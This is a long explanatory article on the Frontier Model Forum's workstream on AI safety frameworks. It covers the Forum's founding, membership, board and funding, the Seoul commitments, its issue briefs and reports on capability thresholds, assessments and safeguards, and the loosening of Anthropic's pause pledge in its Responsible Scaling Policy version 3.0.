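# The Frontier Model Forum's workstream on AI safety frameworks: how it began and how it works

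## How the Forum was founded and why it took up safety frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit through which companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, work together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. About a year later, the Forum opened a workstream on safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer sets out in advance which abilities in a model would be dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them.

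The publications that the Forum credits with the idea of safety frameworks appeared two months after its launch. It took up the idea only after its members had promised two governments that they would write such frameworks by a fixed date.

### The launch in July 2023

The four founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023 in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2023) and the others each published. The Forum was to advance safety research, identify best practices for developing and releasing models, share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the founders planned to concentrate on best practices, research, and secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks. The statement did not mention safety frameworks. Its most concrete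 promise was a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks for testing what frontier models can do.

A company could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety, and was willing to take part in joint projects and support the Forum's operations. The founders defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excluded every existing model, so no company could have been deploying one. Presumably the founders meant companies at or near the leading edge.

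The founders gave less detail about how the Forum would run. They promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds to guide its strategy and priorities, along with a charter, governance and funding arrangements, and a working group and executive board to lead the effort. They planned to consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design within weeks.

The timing suggests one motive. Five days earlier the White House had announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, as Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out. According to the text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies had pledged to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards. The founders did not mention that pledge in their July statement, but all four had made it, and the Forum fits it closely. Ee and O'Brien thought that White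 House backing might also ease a worry about antitrust law, which can make competitors wary of cooperating even on safety. They noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the pledge and were missing from the Forum. (Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.)

On launch day, Confino (2023) gave a less flattering description in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be ...*, a report for Fortune that called the Forum a trade organization that meant to help craft new regulations. The headline described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum rejected that label in 2024, writing that its goal was "to inform and educate, not to lobby". The founding statement partly supports both views. It contains no position on any bill, but the founders did want to "support and feed into" government initiatives, including the G7's work on AI. Companies that help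 write the accepted standard of good practice also influence regulation, whether or not they lobby.

### The first executive director

Chris Meserole became the Forum's first executive director on 25 October 2023. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. According to his biography on the Forum's website, he has a background in interpretable machine learning and computational social science, co-led an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism, and organised unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security. He had also testified on AI-enabled surveillance and repression.

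OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) described his remit in almost the same words as the four founding aims. The announcement also introduced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research and repeated the promise of an advisory board in "the coming months". It included the first product of the Forum's technical working group, a common definition of red teaming, which means attacking an AI system as an adversary might in order to find harmful abilities or outputs. The members wanted shared terms and concepts so that researchers, governments and companies could start from the same place. The announcement, made in October 2023, did not mention safety frameworks, although one founder had adopted one the month before. A year later, the members approached frameworks in much the same way as they had red teaming.

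### What a safety framework is and where the idea came from

The key part of the definition in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks is that a developer specifies thresholds, safety evaluations and safeguards before it builds the models they will apply to. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place.

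One example is version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and placed Claude 2 at level 2. One threshold for level 3 is that access to the model would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

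The test is a set of evaluations for early signs of that ability. The main safeguard is security. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) well enough that hackers or terrorists without state backing would be unlikely to steal them. If the tests show warning signs and the security is not ready, Anthropic must pause training. Anthropic can release the model only if leading experts also spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and fail to get seriously useful help from it.

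Anthropic chose to test every three months, and also every time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods, so better methods raise it just as bigger machines do. Anthropic aimed to have the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute before the real threshold. If a model only just passed one round, the next round should catch it after fourfold growth, while it was still short of the danger point. This depends on the tests being accurate, though, and Anthropic conceded that their design was a young area of research and that nobody could truly establish an upper limit on what a generative model can do. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

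When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited ARC Evals (now METR), a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, with "originating and spearheading" the approach. METR's own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), came out on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy. It lists what a good policy needs: limits on the abilities a developer can safely handle, protections adequate to those limits, evaluations that give early warning, a readiness to pause when protections fall behind, and ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its commitments.

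METR's main argument was that such a policy should appeal to people who disagree about the danger. It commits developers to stop if dangerous abilities appear, which addresses the concerns of people who favour a moratorium, but lets them keep building until then, which suits people who think the worry is premature. The policy depends on accurate evaluations, and METR admitted there was no guarantee that anyone could build tests that catch the real warning signs without constant false alarms.

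METR also addressed the objection that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It proposed an escape clause under which a developer might continue past its own limits if it judged the risk from competitors unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe. This is the weakest part of the proposal, since the developer decides when the clause applies. Common rules among competitors would reduce the need for the clause, which is a reason for an industry body to take an interest, although METR did not suggest the Forum for that role. METR did not think voluntary policies would be enough. After some readers worried that it did, it edited the text in October 2023 to make clear that such policies were not a substitute for regulation.

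### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

Eight months later, on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit (21 May 2024), Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company that had not yet published a safety framework promised governments that it would publish one before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include all six companies that then belonged to the Forum. Two of the six, Amazon and Meta, had joined the day before. The other ten signatories include Zhipu.ai of China, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

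AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full wording, which follows the pattern of threshold, test and safeguard. Companies commit to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", monitor how close their models come to them, and explain how they will keep risks below them. If no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds, they promise not to develop or deploy the model. They also commit to assign responsibility for this work inside the company and to be open about how they carry it out.

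The commitments leave the companies much freedom. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may express them as model abilities, estimates of risk or in other ways. It may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher and Turing Award winner, welcomed them in the British government's release but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

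A company could therefore sign in good faith and still have little idea what its framework should contain. Meserole pointed to that gap in the same release, saying the Forum looked forward to working with industry, government and scientists "to turn the commitments into practice".

### The workstream of August 2024

The Frontier Model Forum's next progress update, dated 29 August 2024, listed safety frameworks last among five workstreams and covered them in three sentences. The Forum wrote that it had begun work on frameworks and that every member had signed the Seoul commitments, and so had to publish a framework before the Paris summit. It aimed to "develop shared understandings around common elements of safety frameworks" and to make them public. The deadline was less than six months away and clearly connected to the workstream, though the Forum did not explicitly give it as the reason.

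The deadline probably put more pressure on some members than on others. When the Forum gave examples of published frameworks that November, three came from members (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and a fourth from Magic, a company outside the Forum. It listed none from Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. A company that has already published a framework has some reason to want the "common elements" to resemble its own, while a company starting from nothing may want there to be few.

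Public announcements are poor evidence of whether any such argument took place. They are good evidence of dates and of the purposes the Forum was prepared to state, but in them the Forum speaks for all its members. It has named no person or firm as the workstream's proposer, either in the August update or on the later page *Safety Frameworks Workstream*. That page does not mention Seoul or Paris. It gives a more general reason, that the field needs to learn how to create, implement and evaluate safety measures, and a longer list of ambitions, including standardised evaluation protocols and reporting requirements. Either the purpose had grown by then or the Forum had chosen to describe it differently.

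METR was working on the same question, and on the day of the progress update it published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a study of what the companies' existing policies share. In 2023 METR had hoped that third parties would compare and criticise such policies, and with this study it did some of that itself. The Forum differed from METR in that its member firms had written several of these policies and were about to write more.

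All six members published frameworks. In the introduction to its first technical report, in April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed 12 developers that had done so, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were not on the list.

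## Who takes part and who decides

Six of the 12 developers that had published safety frameworks by April 2025 belonged to the Forum. Those six companies pay for the Forum and appoint its board. The Forum can consult the other developers, academics and civil society groups, but none of them has a vote.

### What a company must show to join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page gives three criteria. One requires a company to provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.

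For this purpose the Forum has replaced the founders' definition of a frontier model, which no existing model could meet. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for high-risk abilities. A company can therefore trail the leader by several months and still qualify. The Forum chose a broad definition so that more companies could contribute.

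A company must also show the Forum a track record of safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must review the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, through processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

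Finally, a company must commit to joining the Forum's workshops and activities, and to funding the Forum's safety efforts for at least three years.

The safety criterion requires a company to have guidelines and processes but sets no minimum for how strict they must be. It also does not seem to require a finished safety framework, since the Forum's November 2024 examples included none from Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. None of the criteria provides for an outside body to check a company's evidence.

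### The six members

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders on 20 May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's announcement, they had to show that they were developing or already deploying frontier models, and that they had a record of building safety measures into development.

The same six firms were members on 4 June 2026, when Meserole (2026) named them in *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. A saved copy of the Frontier Model Forum homepage from August 2026 shows only the four founders, but the other two names may have been lost when the page was saved. The Forum's news list records Amazon and Meta joining and has no entry for either leaving. If Amazon and Meta's three-year commitment began on the day they joined, it runs until May 2027.

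All six members are American. At the June hearing, Meserole estimated that leading foreign models were four to six months behind leading US ones, down from 12 to 18 months (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). By that estimate, the best foreign developers would meet the Forum's definition of frontier AI, but none is a member.

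### The board and the budget

Meserole runs the Forum, and an operating board of member representatives oversees him. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq has republished. In that return the Forum reported five voting directors, apparently the four founders' representatives and Meserole himself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* has one representative for each of the six firms:

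| Firm | Board member | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
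| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, work in policy or public affairs. Crampton's title suggests a role in governing Microsoft's own use of AI, and Foster's could be either policy or technical. None of the titles is plainly technical. The firms' technical staff can still contribute through the workstreams, and a board that approves plans and budgets doesn't have to consist of engineers. But it does mean that most of the people overseeing the Forum deal with governments for their companies.

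In its first-year return, the Forum reported that each company director worked an average of one hour a week, unpaid, compared with 40 hours for Meserole. The permanent staff was also small. In March 2024, five months before it announced the workstream on safety frameworks, the Forum hired its first employee after Meserole.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. It reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year, which seems to have ended in June 2024, and $3 million for the next. Those totals would fit a fee of $500,000 a year from each member, with four founders at first and then six members, although neither the return nor the annual report gives the fee. If that guess is right, the three-year minimum costs a new member about $1.5 million.

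The Forum spent only $1.03 million in its first year, including $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising, and kept the rest. In the annual report it divides its spending between programmes, administration and "development", which seems to mean recruiting members and raising fees. Programmes appear to have taken 55% in the 2024 financial year and 61% in 2025. Administration fell from 42% to 35%, and development rose from 3% to 4%. (The order of the figures suggests which year is which, and they add up to 100 only in these two groupings.)

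In 2023 the founders also promised an advisory board, which would have given outsiders a formal role. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's governance page still included plans for a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society. By September 2026 the plan was gone from that page, and no such board appears in the annual report. The Forum seems to have dropped the idea without publicly explaining why. Board members would have had no vote, but they would have had a recognised position from which to object to the Forum's guidance. Outside experts now take part only when the Forum invites them.

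### The argument over self-regulation

AI developers fund and control the Forum, and each has an interest in safety framework guidance that it can meet cheaply. Established firms might also gain from rules that newcomers find hard to follow.

Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, raised a related worry with Confino when the Forum launched. He thought any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking could count as lobbying, and he assumed that nobody approaches a policymaker out of altruism. He also thought regulators would always be behind, because companies know how they built their models and what data they used. But he did not think companies should stay away, since lawmakers need their knowledge and still have the power to make the rules. He held that lawmakers, not companies, must guard against undue influence.

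According to its tax return, the Forum has a conflict-of-interest policy that directors must sign a statement every year saying they have read and will follow. Some must also disclose financial interests and family relationships. These disclosures do little about the main conflict, which is that nearly every director works for a company whose models the guidance covers.

The Forum replies that it informs and doesn't lobby. Its US tax category, 501(c)(6), covers business associations and allows lobbying, but the Forum has a policy against it.

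The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five public comments that the Forum sent to US agencies between September 2024 and March 2026. Four responded to government drafts or requests for information on technical subjects, as any trade body or university might: the misuse of dual-use models, the safety of chemical and biological models, a draft standard for testing AI, and the security of AI agents. The other, sent in March 2025, was more political because it concerned the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Meserole told the June 2026 hearing that the Forum had used it to encourage the government to develop its own expertise in testing models. This recommendation is modest and sensible, but it is still advice about what the government should do.

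In his testimony, Meserole wrote that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", and he endorsed no bill. When a congressman asked at the hearing whether the United States needed a strategy for models that anyone can download, he declined to give a view. But he also wrote that policymakers should prioritize strengthening existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, making clear what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and clarifying when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public.

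He particularly stressed "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, on an industrial scale and against the owner's terms of service. Meserole argued that this transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real security problem. It also lets competitors catch up cheaply with the companies that fund the Forum. According to Hendrix's transcript, Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made the Forum wary of even discussing how to detect distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it. He suggested that some improvements would be easy.

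The Forum's reply is fair if lobbying means campaigning for or against particular legislation. On Fagan's broader definition, the Forum does lobby, at least sometimes. Its members also lose little by its restraint, because they can speak for themselves. Google sent its own witness, Sandra Joyce, to the same hearing, where she argued that AI needed regulation and that the government had to regulate it well.

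### Guidance without enforcement

Members must publish their own guidelines and take part in workshops, but the membership criteria don't require them to follow the Forum's guidance. The criteria include no audit of a member's framework and no penalty for ignoring the common position. This probably makes it easier for firms with quite different frameworks to agree. It also means that a piece of Forum guidance is not, on its own, evidence that any member follows it.

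Two Democrats at the June hearing criticised voluntary arrangements in general. Delia Ramirez wanted legal duties instead of pledges, and wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. She pointed to a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed, which would require third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Seth Magaziner praised Anthropic for alerting the government and other companies to the hacking abilities of its Mythos model before a wide release, but thought it dangerous to hope that the next developer would choose to do the same. Neither was talking about the Forum, but the objection applies to its guidance, which can help a developer that wants to be careful but can't make other developers be careful.

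### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders have since started work on a separate body. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed over Washington's role. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

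On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave details from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The three companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but according to Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that effort stalled because too few people in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order.

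The companies based the proposed authority on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Like FINRA, it would set standards for its own industry, covering tests before a model's release, reports of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. However, FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel brokers, while the companies have not said what powers their authority would have.

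李 gives the fullest account of the report in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In that account, the authority would also define how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. The Forum's workstream has a similar purpose, though 李 expected the new body to have more power to act than the Forum and perhaps to take part in testing. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

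Membership was also unsettled. The companies did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of openly released models, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared the standards would become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers would have little part in writing them. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, saying companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry about risk. Stan named Clegg, who had welcomed Meta into the Forum in 2024, among recent critics of industry self-policing.

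By 1 October the White House had its own voluntary accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the signatories and that the terms included internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. The accord is separate from the planned authority, which does not seem to have launched by early December 2026.

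## How the issue briefs are made and what they say

An issue brief is a short paper in which the Frontier Model Forum sets out a preliminary shared view on one question. The Forum's list of publications had 18 of them by September 2026. Two are specifically about safety frameworks. One, from November 2024, covers what a framework should contain, and the other, from February 2025, covers thresholds. Since no member has to follow the briefs, they are useful mainly as evidence of what six competing companies could agree to put in writing. The strength of that evidence depends on how the Forum produces them.

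### From discussion to publication

The Forum describes its method in a sentence or two near the start of each brief. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* drew on the Seoul commitments, the frameworks that member firms had already published, and "expert input". *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) drew on experts inside the Forum and in the wider AI safety and security community. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) came out of "expert discussions" among member firms and outside biosafety specialists.

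The Frontier Model Forum has given details about meetings only for its biosafety work. It wrote in its annual report that a working group of internal and external experts had met "bi-monthly" (which could mean twice a month or every two months) and had informed three briefs. The workstream on safety frameworks probably works in a similar way, because membership commits companies to joining workshops. None of these texts mentions interviews.

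The next step is "careful review", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page. The Forum promises "rigorous expert review" on its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, explaining that papers on AI and cyber threats can create security risks of their own. It does not say on either page who the reviewers are or whether a single member or the operating board can block a text.

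The Thresholds brief names no authors, and the Components brief seems not to either. Neither brief records any dissent or gives a rule for deciding when the members agree. The "preliminary consensus among member firms" in the Components brief could mean that all six companies approved every sentence, or that nobody objected strongly enough to stop publication. Readers also can't tell whether the outside experts endorsed the result or only answered some questions.

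The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more open process is possible. It lists its writers, advisers and reviewers, describes how drafts passed from one group to the next, and makes the chair ultimately responsible. Five of the Forum's six members, all but Amazon, appear among the industry reviewers. A five-page brief can't be expected to match a report backed by governments and more than 100 experts, but listing its contributors would take little effort. The Forum may have left names out so that companies' staff could speak freely.

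### The five components

The Forum published the Components brief on 8 November 2024, three months before the Paris deadline, and meant it partly for "firms seeking to create their own safety frameworks". Half of its own members were apparently in that position. In footnotes, the Frontier Model Forum matched each component to the numbered Seoul commitments:

| Component | What a framework should do | Seoul commitments |
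|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Identify severe risks and analyse how a model could lead to them | I |
| Capability and risk thresholds | Define the levels at which risk without safeguards would be unacceptable, and give reasons | II, and I for outside input |
| Capability and risk assessment | Explain how and how often the firm will test whether a model has reached a threshold | I and II |
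| Risk mitigation | Describe the safeguards at each threshold and what the firm will do if they fall short | III, IV and V |
| Risk governance | Set out internal compliance, oversight, updates and the role of outsiders | VI, VII and VIII |

The footnotes cover all eight commitments, so a company that completed the five components could reasonably claim to have written the framework it promised. (One of them contains a slip: the clause about consulting home governments is in Commitment II, not I.)

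Much of the brief rearranges the Seoul text into an outline a company could use for its own framework. The Seoul commitments left the choice of risks to each company, but the Forum named cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as two areas that frameworks should cover. It also added suggestions on how often to test, for instance whenever a model's capabilities grow by a factor of two, four or six.

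Two of those numbers match members' policies. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI tested at every doubling, according to a passage that METR quotes. The Forum seems to have borrowed the numbers without tying them to effective compute. A company can estimate effective compute, but nobody has a unit for measuring when a model's ability in biology has doubled.

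The wording is softest on the parts that would let outsiders check a company's work. A framework "should define clear capability or risk thresholds", but on governance it "may list" the commitments that ensure internal compliance, "to the extent feasible", and firms should "consider" committing to share information about their assessments.

The Forum promised later briefs on governance, including how third parties might assess whether a company keeps to its framework. By September 2026, its publications list had no brief devoted to such assessments. The closest publication is the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a longer technical report that covers outside checks on a model's tests and safeguards but excludes broader auditing.

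In the Components brief, the Forum called its list non-exhaustive and accepted that other approaches might also satisfy the Seoul commitments. It mentioned "systems with increasingly autonomous capabilities" as a possible further area of risk, but found no broad consensus on which areas to add.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three members with published frameworks, all already had thresholds for some form of autonomy, such as a model that could copy itself across servers or automate AI research, so the doubts presumably came from one or more of the other three members. Meta's framework, published the following February, covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, according to METR.

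### The promise to hold back

The brief's boldest claim is that companies commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until their safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that this commitment "is present in all existing safety frameworks".

For the four frameworks that the Forum cited, the claim roughly holds. Passages that METR collected at the time show what each company had promised:

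- Anthropic would withdraw a released model if even interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, and would pause the training of equally capable models until its security was ready.
- OpenAI would release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and would develop further only those it rated "high" or lower.
- Google DeepMind was looser. It would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.
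- Magic made safeguards a condition of wide release if its tests showed a dangerous ability. METR later counted it among the companies with conditions for halting development, but not among those with conditions for halting deployment.

The claim is therefore fair if "restricting" can mean holding back at either stage, and doubtful if it has to mean both.

By December 2025 the claim was no longer true of the whole field. METR compared 12 frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither. All six Forum members' frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and all but Amazon's had conditions for halting development.

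METR checked only whether a framework included such conditions, and some are easy to satisfy. For example, OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains when it decides on a release. Google DeepMind can treat its security as adequate if it matches the protection given to other models with similar abilities.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the first framework, released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called it the policy's most significant update yet. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development and adopted more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

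The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change and was written by someone who had pushed for it at Anthropic. The writer pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

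If that is right, the promise was weaker in 2024 than the Components brief suggests. At least one of the four commitments depended on what competitors did, much as in the escape clause METR proposed in 2023, and the Forum did not mention this condition.

The exact wording of such promises also matters more now, because California's Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that promises unconditionally to pause may therefore have a legal duty to do so, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

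### Thresholds, from one text to the next

The Forum's Components brief described capability thresholds as current best practice but allowed for other kinds, and left the comparison for later. The Thresholds brief, published on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, made that comparison and distinguished four kinds of threshold.

A compute threshold is based on how much computing power went into training a model. This is easy to measure, but better methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it, so the Forum recommended compute thresholds only as a first filter. A risk threshold caps the probability and size of the harm. Aviation regulators set one when they limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have nothing similar.

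A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. It is more closely tied to harm than a threshold based on computing power and easier to measure than one based on risk, but it may not account for how people will actually use the model. To set an outcome-based threshold, a company starts with an outcome it considers intolerable, identifies scenarios that would lead to it, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of them.

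The brief's source for outcome-based thresholds is a Meta announcement dated 3 February 2025, four days before the brief. Either the Forum revised its text very quickly or it knew about the announcement in advance. In both cases, it broadened the shared account to include a member's different method. The Forum called capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between risk and compute thresholds, and thought outcome-based ones might be a promising compromise too. It did not settle how a company should decide that a model has crossed a threshold, or how to use several kinds of threshold together.

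The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a technical report of 18 June 2025, goes further by describing two thresholds used in sequence. A model crosses the first, an "enabling capability threshold", when it gains an ability that could make extreme harm possible without extra safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. Crossing this threshold does not show that the model will cause harm, but the company must then examine the model more closely and may have to add safeguards. The second threshold determines whether the company can release the model, or train it further, with those safeguards in place.

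The report also contains the clearest evidence of disagreement among the members, which is over what to compare a model's risk with. One option is a fixed baseline, such as the risks that existed in 2023. This keeps the comparison consistent, but a company that sticks to it could fall behind less careful competitors. The other option is to count only marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

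The trouble with marginal risk is that small additions accumulate, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company refuses to release any model that raises the chance of some disaster by more than one percentage point. Ten models in a row that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would add nine. In June 2025 the members' positions were as follows:

| Firm | Baseline, or allowance for what others do |
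|---|---|
| Amazon | Compares the model with publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | Uses a fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment, but may reconsider safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google | May adjust security if similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| Meta | Counts only outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not already allow |
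| Microsoft | Compares the model with available tools and information, including models that anyone can download |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a rival has released a similar model without them, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and OpenAI discloses the change |

A single framework can mix the two approaches. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

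The Forum left the question open. It suggested that developers might commit to safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. Such a rule would keep one company from falling below the rest, but it would not stop them all from lowering their standards together. Anthropic changed its policy eight months later and complained about competitors, which suggests the danger was real.

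The Frontier Model Forum's report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applied the same ideas to cyber risks alone. The Forum saw an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

The companies' own definitions, which the Forum printed together, are less uniform. Amazon's covers help for a "moderately skilled actor". Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's mention no level of skill, and Meta's describe outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. One of the members' two shared thresholds depends on what counts as "significant" help. Fifteen months after the Components brief, the Forum conceded that the members had no shared definition of the term, and that this makes companies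 hard to compare.

### What the technical reports add

The Forum published four general technical reports between April and August 2025, before the one on cyber risks. They are longer than the briefs and have a different purpose. The first report has roughly 11,000 words, compared with about 2,000 in the Components brief. When the Forum introduced the series, it wrote that developers increasingly agreed on the structure of frameworks but still varied significantly in how they put them into practice. It hoped more uniform practice would let people compare one company's assurances with another's.

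The extra detail did not make the guidance stricter. In the Components brief the Forum wrote mostly about what frameworks should contain, whereas in the reports it wrote mostly about what developers do or might do. It presented the first, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), as a "field-wide perspective", though one based mainly on its members' practices. That report is the most useful of the four for seeing how a company decides that a model has not crossed a threshold. It covers three methods, each more demanding than the one before:

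1. In a relative capability assessment, the company compares the new model's test scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology, for example, the company can infer that it is no more dangerous there.
2. In a bottleneck assessment, the company tests for a specific skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. If the model cannot supply the skill, the obstacle remains.
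3. In a threat simulation assessment, novices attempt a harmless version of the steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and the company measures how much the model improves their success.

The first method is quick but works only if the earlier judgement was right. The second works only if the experts found the real obstacle. The third avoids that assumption but takes much more time and many more people. The Forum did not recommend a fixed order, but suggested that the comparison requiring fewer resources is usually enough for models below the frontier.

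The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the third report, surveys safeguards and their weaknesses. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, for instance, but a model may work out the missing knowledge from harmless sources, and removing all research on pathogens would also make it useless for work on vaccines. Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" something, but a small amount of further training may reverse this. The Forum reported that developers rely more on protections they apply after release.

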